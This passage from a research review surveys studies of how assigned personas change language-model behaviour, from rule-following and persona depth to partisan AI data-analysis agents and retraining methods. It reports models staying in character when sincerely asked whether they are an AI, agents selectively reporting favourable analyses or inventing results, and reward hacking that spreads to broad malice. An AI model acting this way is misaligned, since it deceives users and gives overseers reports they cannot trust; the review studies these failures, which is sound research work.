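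The table shows how adding the role changed each model's results, in percentage points of the scale. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* used a program to check the rules and a judging model with checklists for the other two measures. A negative number in the last column means the model included more unsupported specifics, such as citations and statistics.

| Model | Following the rules | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
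|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Every model broke the rules more often when given a role, and larger Qwen models did no better than small ones. The role made most models' answers more expert, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth and lost 4.6 points in factual correctness. The researchers also warn that roles encourage unsupported detail, but their figures support this only weakly, since the largest change was 2.5 points and two models improved slightly.

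The role and the rules had equal standing, so authority cannot explain the failures. A model could also have satisfied both, because a cardiologist can answer without using commas. More likely, the role evokes a kind of document, such as a clinical guideline, and the model follows its usual headings, caveats and punctuation even when they break the rules. Length may also contribute, because a longer answer has more chances to include a forbidden word. The later turns are harder to interpret because the simulated user was responding to different answers in the two versions.

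The result is discouraging for objectivity, but it is only indirect evidence. Models get much more practice during post-training at being fair than at avoiding commas, so a role might weaken a request for objectivity less than it weakens a request to avoid commas.

### Asking a model to step out of character

Personascope (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is a set of 30 test items that measures how deeply a model adopts a persona. One item asks the model to step out of any character and identify itself as the language model it is. If the model still answers in character, for instance by claiming to be Lord Voldemort, the item counts as a success for the persona.

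The researchers combined such items into a score from 0 to 1 for persona depth. A second score, value drift, measures how far the persona moves the model towards harmful behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and the physicist Marie Curie.

With a short system prompt for Voldemort, Llama scored 0.96 for depth and Claude 0.35. Llama's average is so high that it almost certainly stayed in character in most of the trials where it was asked to step out. Staying in character would break the rule in Anthropic's constitution if a user sincerely wanted to know what they were talking to. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity and mostly answered as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues think that Anthropic's training makes Claude resist personas, but they did not test this.

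A deep persona often changed the models' values very little. "Spiral", a mystical persona known from conversations with GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a test of its values. The Curie persona was also deep and harmless. How the persona was assigned also mattered. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Voldemort whether it had received a system prompt or only biographical examples, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it gave advice after the system prompt and refused after the examples.

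The Voldemort system prompt was an exception to the pattern, producing both deep adoption and high value drift in GPT-4.1 and Llama. The researchers found no configuration with high drift and a shallow persona. They suggest that a model has to adopt a persona as an identity before the persona changes its behaviour.

Personas can change a model's judgement without much effect on its value-drift score. Five of the six parts of the score measure refusals and alignment, so a persona registers only if it makes the model more harmful. A landlord persona that turned every answer about rent control against tenants would score close to zero. Personas had large effects on the political questionnaires, which measured that kind of change.

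Wording also affected these results. When the researchers asked one fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself, it gave the persona's version in 80% of cases if the question was leading and in none if it was open, though most configurations had only eight samples per item. An operator who wants to know whether a product stays in character should therefore try several wordings of the request.

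### Why a persona reaches so far

Personas often affect behavior that they don't mention. In the political tests, personas with positions only on economics and government also changed answers about tradition, and here a job title made models worse at following formatting rules. In one family of explanations, the model represents a persona as a whole character, so an instruction about one trait also brings in the rest of the character.

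Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is the most general of these. They propose that a model treats what it reads as evidence about which character is speaking, then behaves as that character would in other respects too. Much of the support for this comes from training. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can become malicious in unrelated ways, apparently because cheating suggests a bad character. The unrelated malicious behavior largely disappears if the training prompts ask for the cheating, since someone who cheats on request isn't necessarily a bad person.

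A formula makes the idea more precise:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c, prompt)

The sum runs over the characters c that could be speaking. The first factor is the weight the model gives each character after reading the prompt, and the second is the chance that that character would give the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two characters fit the description of the economist who is convinced that job-training schemes work equally well. One is an advocate, who reports "supported" in 90% of runs, and the other is a careful believer, who does so in 60%. The model then reports "supported" in 75% of runs. If the prompt adds "be objective", and this phrase is three times as likely to appear in a text about the careful believer as in one about the advocate, the advocate's weight falls from 50% to 25% and the careful believer's rises to 75%. The share of "supported"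 reports falls to 67.5%.

The request for objectivity has worked, but only by choosing among convinced economists. The persona instruction has ruled out a detached analyst, who might report "supported" in half of all runs. Many people with strong convictions consider themselves objective, so the two instructions don't look contradictory. A model could keep the economist's conclusions and adopt a more measured tone.

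Researchers have measured some of the internal machinery that this account needs. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. They collected a model's internal vectors while it displayed a trait and while it did not, averaged each set and subtracted one from the other:

v = mean(vectors with the trait) − mean(vectors without the trait)

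The result is a direction, v, inside the model. System prompts that encouraged the trait moved the model along v before it began its answer, and the size of the movement predicted how strongly the trait would appear. Adding v to the model's vectors during a response produced the trait without any instruction, which shows that the direction has a causal effect. Training a model on data that encouraged one bad trait also often strengthened others. This supports the idea that traits tend to occur together, although this evidence comes from training, not prompts.

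In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and looked for the main direction along which the models' internal vectors for those roles differed. It ran from roles similar to the default Assistant, such as consultant, evaluator and analyst, to very different ones, such as ghost and hermit. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity.

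A model's position on the Assistant axis is probably a poor measure of its bias. A model playing an analyst who believes in technology stocks is still playing an analyst, so it should be close to the Assistant even if every report it writes favours the same companies.

There is good evidence that a prompt can move a model along directions linked to character traits, and that these directions affect its behaviour. It is plausible but less well established that a persona in a prompt changes many traits together because the model has inferred a whole character. The idea that a model treats "be objective" as something for the character to do in its own way is conjecture.

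Some results fit the conjecture. Gupta and colleagues closed most of the gap between disabled and able-bodied personas by adding a suitable profession, which changes the character. An instruction to avoid stereotypes left most of the gap in place. But the attention experiments on the neutrality gap suggest an explanation that doesn't involve characters, in which the description of a person directly affects how the model compares the options.

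Researchers could help separate the two explanations by finding the direction in an open model that corresponds to the economist's conviction, then measuring how far the model moves along it with and without an objectivity instruction. If the conviction stays as strong while the prose becomes more cautious, the model is probably playing an economist who considers himself objective. If the conviction weakens and the verdicts still differ, something else must explain the difference, perhaps another link between the persona and the options. Nobody appears to have published this measurement.

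## Can a persona change the result of a careful data analysis?

A persona can change the result, at least when the question leaves the analyst many choices. AI agents with opposed political beliefs have reported conflicting results from the same data, and reviewers found no major error in most of their reports. It is less clear whether a belief alone is enough. In two other studies, beliefs changed conclusions little or not at all, while an instruction to look for supporting results changed them a great deal.

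An AI agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. To turn a dataset into a result, it has to choose variables, a sample, a statistical model and controls (other factors the statistical model adjusts for). An analysis path is the full set of these choices. Many questions in social science allow hundreds of reasonable paths, so a persona can influence the result without causing anything a reviewer would call a mistake.

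### Opposed beliefs, one dataset

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents four research questions, on immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The immigration data came from surveys of about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016.

For each question, the researchers wrote two opposed personas and ran 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with each. On immigration, one persona was a scientist who wants much tougher laws and believes that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other wants the laws relaxed and believes that immigration may even increase support. Neither prompt asked for a particular result, and both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment".

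The agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two personas' average estimates were 2.0 percentage points apart, which is large compared with the median estimate of −0.17 percentage points across all the acceptable analyses the agents tried. Human research teams with opposed views differed by 2.8 percentage points when they analysed the same surveys, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap (calculated from unrounded figures). The gap in statistical significance was much larger.

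The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any systematic link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The personas still reported different effects, and because both had the same shuffled data, the difference had to come from their choices. The gap also appeared on both the real and the shuffled data when the researchers switched to OpenAI's Codex agent.

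An independent AI reviewer passed 86% of the final reports as free of major methodological errors. Three human experts checked each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 78% of them. These rates are less surprising given that another agent had already repaired faulty statistical inference in the reports, and that reviewers saw a summary of one chosen analysis without the others the original agent had tried. Their instructions also told them that choosing a different defensible measure or model is not a mistake. The review could show that each report was defensible by itself, but it could not detect how the original agent had chosen which analysis to report.

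### Exploration, then selection

Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it ran ten analyses, and it could see its earlier results when planning the next ones. At the end it picked one of its 100 analyses as its main finding. This let the researchers split the final persona gap into parts. If G₁ and G₁₀ are the average gaps in the first and last rounds, and G_final is the gap between the chosen findings, then:

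exploration = G₁₀ − G₁

selection = G_final − G₁₀

In the first round, the personas obtained similar results. Their results diverged as they explored, and diverged more when they chose main findings that suited their beliefs.

The measure of immigration is the clearest example. A researcher can use the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of the population born abroad, or the flow, meaning net migration over a period. Both are reasonable, but they tend to lead to opposite results in these data. With other choices held constant, using stocks multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using flows multiplied them by 5.3. An analysis with an even chance of a positive estimate would have about a 10% chance with stocks and 84% with flows.

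The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using stocks were 0.62 times as high. If the anti-immigration agents had used flows in 20% of their analyses, the pro-immigration agents would have used them in about 35%. This is a moderate preference, and the two personas' analyses overlapped heavily. But the same pattern appeared in the other choices, such as which countries to include and how to handle differences between them. The more a choice tended to produce positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

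Two agents can respond differently to the same early result. Suppose both find that support for welfare is lower in countries where the stock of immigrants is high. The anti-immigration agent can accept the negative estimate and next check it with different controls. The pro-immigration agent can suspect that countries with many immigrants differ in other ways, and switch to immigrant flows to study recent change. A good referee might recommend either step, but the agents are biased in which results they question.

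The procedure made this kind of bias easy. Every round began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question", so the agents were reminded of their beliefs ten times. They also had to choose one result after seeing all 100. A careful statistician would usually choose the main analysis in advance, or at least report how the result varied across the other analyses. The experiment therefore shows how personas affect competent analyses when the agents are free to choose which result to report. Personas might have less influence under a stricter procedure.

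### Expecting a result and searching for one

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had already studied persona effects on a larger scale in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (February 2026). They ran 4,946 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The agents tested three hypotheses, each on its own dataset: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely.

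A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and excluded runs with serious problems such as invented results. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The table shows how the five personas differed and how often the auditor excluded their runs.

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
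| Standard | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the most supportive defensible analysis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise the evidence at any cost | 57% |

In all four models, runs with the strong confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs with the negative persona. The difference was 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

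Most of this shift came from the orders to search for support. The negative and positive personas held opposite expectations, yet Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference in how often they declared a hypothesis supported. The p-values they reported were also largely indistinguishable from those of the standard persona. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

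The range of 34 to 66 points comes from comparing a sceptic with an agent ordered to find support "I DONT CARE HOW", so it doesn't measure the effect of belief. An operator who only tells an agent that a hypothesis is plausible should expect a much smaller shift.

The exclusion rates may be biased because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It excluded 18% of Sonnet's runs, the lowest rate of the four. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient towards analyses like its own.

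### Why the studies disagree about belief

A fixed target probably explains part of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin, after adjustment for other factors. Miao and colleagues let their agents choose both the outcome and the measure of immigration, and the measure of immigration mattered most. But when they reran the immigration experiment with both fixed in advance, a gap between the personas remained, so fixing the target cannot explain all of the disagreement.

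The number of rounds may matter as much. Since Miao and colleagues' personas began with similar results, an experiment that stopped after one round would have found little effect of belief. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), who built *ForkSCOPE* to map the choices in large sets of AI analyses, point out that Miao and colleagues told agents to vary seven specific kinds of choice, while Bertran and colleagues gave more generic instructions. An agent that has to produce 100 varied analyses will almost certainly get some that suit its beliefs.

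The wording of the personas differed too. The positive persona in Bertran and colleagues' study expected confirmation, but its prompt also required "sound analytical practices" and openness about how strong the confirmation was, which amounts to a second objectivity instruction. The personas in the immigration experiment approached the data from their political perspective and trusted their own judgement about which findings were "most credible and important", which comes close to permission to select findings. They also had a strong opinion about what the law should be as well as an expectation about the evidence, while the positive and negative personas had only the expectation.

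Finally, the studies measured different things. A belief can shift an agent's estimate without changing whether the agent declares the hypothesis supported, so an effect that appears in the average estimate may not appear in the yes-or-no verdicts.

A third experiment sharpens the disagreement because it used the same immigration surveys. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both with and without an assigned anti-immigration belief. The belief changed which methods the agents used, but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The agents also did not shift towards the methods that anti-immigration human researchers had favoured, which conflicts directly with the finding about stocks and flows.

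Alizadeh and colleagues also tried an explicit instruction to seek results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. A careful analyst decides in advance how to reach a verdict from many estimates, for example by requiring four of six to be negative and statistically significant. Claude Code left out such a rule under the new instruction. The paper reports this reversal for only one of the two agents.

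The design may explain why belief had so little effect here. Comparing one persona with a neutral prompt gives a smaller contrast than comparing two opposed personas. The average also covered every statistical model the agents ran (about 53 per run for Claude Code and 18 for Codex), so it did not reflect which result an agent chose as its headline. Part of the gap between Miao and colleagues' personas came from that choice. The newer language models may also be more resistant. No team has varied the target, the number of rounds and the persona text separately within one experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

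Still, it is doubtful that giving an agent a belief alone affects its results, and any effect seems to depend on how much freedom the agent has. Instructing the agent to find support for the belief had large effects in both studies that tried it.

### What the order to be rigorous asked for

Miao and colleagues told every agent to be rigorous. Bertran and colleagues' prompts named "rigor, transparency, and evidence-based inference" as the agent's guiding principles. Both are objectivity instructions, but they only require sound methods. They don't require the agent to set its belief aside or to examine welcome results as sceptically as unwelcome ones.

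An agent can satisfy such an order and still favour one side. If it uses the stock of immigrants, calculates its standard errors correctly and reports its methods in full, the analysis is rigorous. The order doesn't require it to consider whether it would have used the same measure if the result had gone the other way. The agents were asked for objectivity in the sense of correctness, on a question with no single correct method, and the researchers then measured objectivity in the sense of invariance.

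Neither study shows how much the order to be rigorous helped, because every persona received it. The agents were 0.020 apart on immigration. If they would have been 0.040 apart without the order, it halved the persona's influence, but if they would have been 0.020 apart anyway, it had no effect. The results do show that the order was not enough to remove the persona's influence, which agrees with the mixed record of direct tests on factual questions.

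The confirmation-seeking prompts in Bertran and colleagues' study are an extreme case. They kept the sentence about rigour but included an instruction to avoid checks such as testing the model on data it had not used. The two instructions had equal rank in the same prompt, and the more specific one clearly affected the conclusions. An operator who sees "rigor" in a system prompt should therefore read the rest of the prompt before trusting the analysis.

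### How good is the human benchmark?

The 72% figure makes agents with personas seem much like human partisans, but it depends on researchers' measurements of the human gap, and there are reasons to doubt those measurements.

The human data come from an experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 researchers, tested whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy before they began. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects on average (0.014) than anti-immigration teams (−0.019), a gap of 0.033. The gap was 0.085 after adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. Five design choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap.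 Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the effect depends on a coding error. They say that Borjas and Breznau's coding effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once this is corrected. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

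The dispute is itself an example of analysts choosing different paths. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found no significant effect in 81 of them. Which versions are reasonable depends largely on whether adjusting for academic discipline is justified and how to code discipline. There were so few anti-immigration teams that the data probably can't settle the matter.

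Another problem with the comparison is that Miao and colleagues labelled human teams "anti-immigration" if they believed the hypothesis. In their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report that researchers' belief in the hypothesis was almost unrelated to their views on immigration policy, with a correlation of −0.08. Belief in the hypothesis also had no significant effect on the estimates. The 0.028 may therefore reflect chance differences between teams more than ideology. The AI personas were more consistently partisan than most of the humans because they combined a belief about the hypothesis with a matching view on immigration policy.

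The experiment with agents is stronger evidence about agents than the human study is about humans. Its researchers assigned the beliefs and recorded every discarded analysis, and Borjas and Breznau could not do either. The 72% figure adds little to that evidence.

Agents and humans also differ in how they analyse data when nobody assigns them a view. *AI "Errors"* (2026) repeated an experiment first run with 164 human teams, and found that AI models used a narrower set of analysis paths and produced much less varied results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), all 150 agents estimated a trend with ordinary least squares, a standard regression method. None measured relative changes, though 58% of the human teams had. Alizadeh and colleagues, however, found that Codex matched the variety of human methods. On the red-card question, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that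 76% of human analyses and 86% of agents' supported the hypothesis, but the agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters while the humans' were spread more evenly.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure, the m-value, for judging whether a reported result is typical of the analyses someone could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis path fixed and imagines new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines new analysis paths:

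m = 2 × min{P(T(A) ≤ t₀), P(T(A) ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis path drawn from a collection of acceptable ones, and T(A) is that path's result. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of paths with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high. It is near 1 when the reported result is in the middle of the collection's results and near 0 when it is at either edge.

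To build the collection, the researchers ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas, and kept every analysis that passed review. This gave 4,392 paths for the immigration question and cost about $100. They compared results by Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its Z-statistic is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

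One human analysis by an anti-immigration team had a Z-statistic of −12.2. Its p-value is practically zero, so the result would be very unlikely to arise by chance under that analysis. But its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses had a Z-statistic that low. Few other reasonable analyses would have produced a similar result.

Of 897 human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' collection. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by humans.

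Another possible explanation is that humans used methods that agents neglect, which would also lead the m-value to flag human analyses. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced, and the narrow habits found in other experiments also support this explanation. Rebuilding the collection with Codex gave very similar m-values, but two AI systems could neglect the same methods. The m-value can't distinguish selective reporting from an unusual analysis chosen for good reasons, which is sometimes the best one.

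The m-value can also miss the bias that personas cause, because it is better at catching extreme claims than a consistent lean. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 0.040 wide, while the two personas' average reports differed by 0.020. Two agents could therefore disagree by 0.020 because of their beliefs, and both could still fall well within that range.

The m-value also treats positive and negative results differently. Most of the agents' analyses gave negative estimates, and the middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a Z-statistic of 3 would count as extreme but one of −5 would not. This asymmetry is appropriate if the lean toward negative estimates reflects the data. But the lean also depends on which measures the agents preferred and on the mix of personas that generated the analyses, so readers need a description of both to interpret an m-value.

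## What reduces a persona's influence besides asking for objectivity?

Retraining a model can greatly reduce a persona's influence, but researchers have mostly tested this on questions with known answers or on unwanted traits. A centrist persona makes political answers milder without changing which side most of them take. Operators who can't retrain a model can drop the persona from tasks where it does harm, or have the model reach its judgement before the persona enters the prompt. The reasoning behind this last approach is the clearest, but little direct evidence supports it.

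### A neutral or kinder persona

*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test with no persona, with a centrist persona and with a persona for each corner of the compass. It used 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format in each case.

They measured the extremeness and direction of individual answers. Extremeness is the share of answers that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Direction, in the table below, is the share that point towards the libertarian left, where most of the larger models lean by default. Random answers would score 0.50 on both measures. Each cell gives the score for the economic axis first, then the social axis.

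| Model | Extremeness, no persona | Extremeness, centrist | Direction, no persona | Direction, centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

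The centrist models often said "agree" where they had previously said "strongly agree", but they took the same side about as often as before. Milder answers pull the overall score towards the centre, so an operator who looked only at that score could mistake them for balanced ones. A model can also score near the centre because the content of the statements hardly affects its answers, as happened with the smallest Gemma model under every persona.

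The researchers also had the models classify the sentiment of 30 debate topics with known labels. Compared with using no persona, the centrist persona lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the partisan ones by 9 to 12. The study did not combine the two kinds of persona, so it doesn't show whether a centrist persona can counteract a partisan one.

Another idea is to give the model a kinder or more honest personality. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) assigned GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 personas that were high or low in one of six traits, including agreeableness and honesty. The models then continued sentences about people from different demographic groups, and a program scored how positive each continuation was.

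The researchers distinguish the overall tone from the gap between groups. If a persona raises the average score for one group from 0.2 to 0.4 and for another from 0.1 to 0.3, the text has become more positive about both groups, but the gap is still 0.1.

The personas often changed the tone in this way, but only a small minority of 144 combinations of model, trait and type of group showed a clear change in the gap, and about seven would do so by chance. In GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11, while high openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09. Feng and colleagues describe this as redistributing bias, though the most common result was no detectable change.

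The same personas did not reliably reduce stereotyped answers to questions where the right answer was "unknown". Even the agreeable and honest personas brought no systematic improvement, and Llama's worst average came from a persona low in honesty. The researchers used short trait descriptions and note that longer personas might do more.

### Using a persona only where it helps

An operator can also keep a persona for some tasks and drop it for others, which might help because a persona's effect varies by task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. But long personas improved scores for extracting information from text by 0.65 on a ten-point scale, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

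The researchers argue that personas strengthen habits from post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, and interfere with recalling facts from pre-training. This explanation fits the MMLU and refusal results. The writing test is less clear, since personas raised scores for reasoning and science but lowered them for mathematics and coding. Scores for single categories had margins of error of up to a full point, so some of these differences may be noise.

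They then built a routing method called PRISM, which decides for each question whether persona-like behaviour is likely to help:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 personas, then answers every question with and without the persona.
2. The model compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
3. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the winning answers without a persona in the prompt.
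4. They train a gate to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer would win. When the model is in use, the gate turns the adapter on for those questions and leaves the original model to answer the rest.

The table compares PRISM with putting a matching expert persona in every prompt. The refusal rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Measure | No persona | Expert persona | PRISM |
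|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU accuracy | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 60.3% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU accuracy | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal rate | 85.5% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal rate | 52.9% | 62.0% | 52.9% |

PRISM avoided the loss of accuracy in all three models, but it preserved only part of the improvement in refusals, and none of it in Llama. Llama's accuracy with an expert persona probably overstates the harm. It scored 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the persona disrupted how the model chose or formatted its answers as well as its recall.

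PRISM was not designed to make a model objective. It selects training examples by having the model itself choose between two answers, and it doesn't check whether opposed personas would reach the same conclusion. A well-organised but one-sided answer from a landlord persona could win both comparisons.

Operators can keep a persona from influencing factual answers, without any training, by sending factual questions to a prompt that contains no persona. The benefit may be small in stronger models, since Basil and colleagues found that expert personas usually didn't change commercial models' scores.

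### Training a model to use or ignore a persona

*PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between an objective mode and a personalised one. Its personas describe the user. The model first learned from 8,000 worked examples, each starting with a marker for its mode. A stronger model wrote the objective examples from the question alone, and the personalised ones from the question and a description of the user.

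The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to teach the model when to use each mode. For every question, the model wrote equal numbers of answers in the two modes. The training signal for an answer combines a comparison with other answers in the same mode and a comparison between the modes:

A = (r − μ_own) + (μ_own − μ_other) = r − μ_other

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ_own and μ_other are the average rewards in its own mode and the other mode. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 80% of objective answers and 50% of personalised ones are correct. A correct answer then gets a signal of +0.5 in objective mode but only +0.2 in personalised mode, while a wrong answer gets −0.5 in objective mode and −0.8 in personalised mode. The model therefore learns both to answer such questions correctly and to prefer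 objective mode for them. The training gives extra weight to the marker because that is where the model chooses a mode.

The table shows average accuracy on five factual and mathematical tests, and on tasks where the model has to choose the response that best suits the user.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Factual, irrelevant user persona | Factual, relevant user persona | Personalised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
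| Original model | 46.0% | 53.1% | 70.9% |
| Two modes described in the prompt | 45.8% | 51.6% | 74.1% |
| Separate program chooses the mode | 51.6% | 53.7% | 75.1% |
| Trained for objective reasoning only | 52.7% | 55.9% | 68.9% |
| PersonaDual | 54.0% | 57.5% | 77.3% |

The comparison score with no persona in the prompt is 54.7%, so an irrelevant persona lowered PersonaDual's score by only 0.7 points. Most of its improvement over the original model seems to come from training in objective reasoning, since a model trained only for that scored 52.7%. The main benefit of having two modes is that PersonaDual also improved at personalised tasks, while the model trained only for objective reasoning became slightly worse at them.

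Describing the modes in the prompt, the version closest to an objectivity instruction, did not help on factual questions. With an irrelevant persona, the model still selected the personalised mode for 62% of them.

PersonaDual's accuracy still depends on the persona. It was 3.5 points higher when the user's background matched the question, although the facts were the same. Some of that difference may come from hints in the matching personas, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing the questions. Mode selection was also less reliable in conversation. After a personalised first question, the model always chose the same mode for the second question as when it was asked alone, but after an objective first question it did so only 84.3% of the time.

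The closest result for personas assigned to the model comes from Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained a model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, with a randomly chosen persona in each prompt. They then tested it on harder problems with 16 other personas, such as experts and a kindergartener. The original model's accuracy ranged from 28.6% with the worst persona to 46.0% with the best. After training without personas, the range was 34.0% to 49.6%. Including personas in the training narrowed it to between 41.0% and 48.6%.

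This didn't make the model worse at playing characters. Its score for consistency in role-play rose from 3.19 to 3.41, whereas ordinary training on correct answers lowered it to 3.06.

Oh and colleagues explain the narrower range with a simplified mathematical model in which training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona. If the factor is 10, one persona's accuracy rises from 40% to 87%, and another's rises from 80% to 98%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 11 because the weaker persona has more room to improve. This training requires a way to check answers, which political questions mostly lack.

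### Removing a persona from the weights

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models unable to adopt a persona even when prompted to. They chose five personas that developers would usually want to remove: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each has a desirable opposite. For example, the opposite of sycophantic is honest and supportive.

Their method, PACE, begins by having the model answer the same questions as both personas. The average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two sets of answers gives a direction for the unwanted persona, much like the directions that Chen and colleagues found for character traits. The researchers then retrain the model with two penalties. The first is:

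penalty = max(0, s_unwanted − s_opposite + m)

Here s is the model's position along that direction just before it answers. It is measured once with a prompt that requests the unwanted persona and once with a prompt that requests the opposite persona. The penalty is zero when s is lower under the unwanted persona than under the opposite one by at least the margin m. The second penalty keeps the rest of the model's internal vector pointing in nearly the same direction as under the opposite persona, so that the model still gives a coherent answer.

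The table shows the results for sycophancy. A judging model scored forgetting from 0 to 100, where 100 means the answers showed no sycophancy even though the model was told to be sycophantic. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Model | Forgetting, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 → 100 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
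| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 74.0 → 71.6 |

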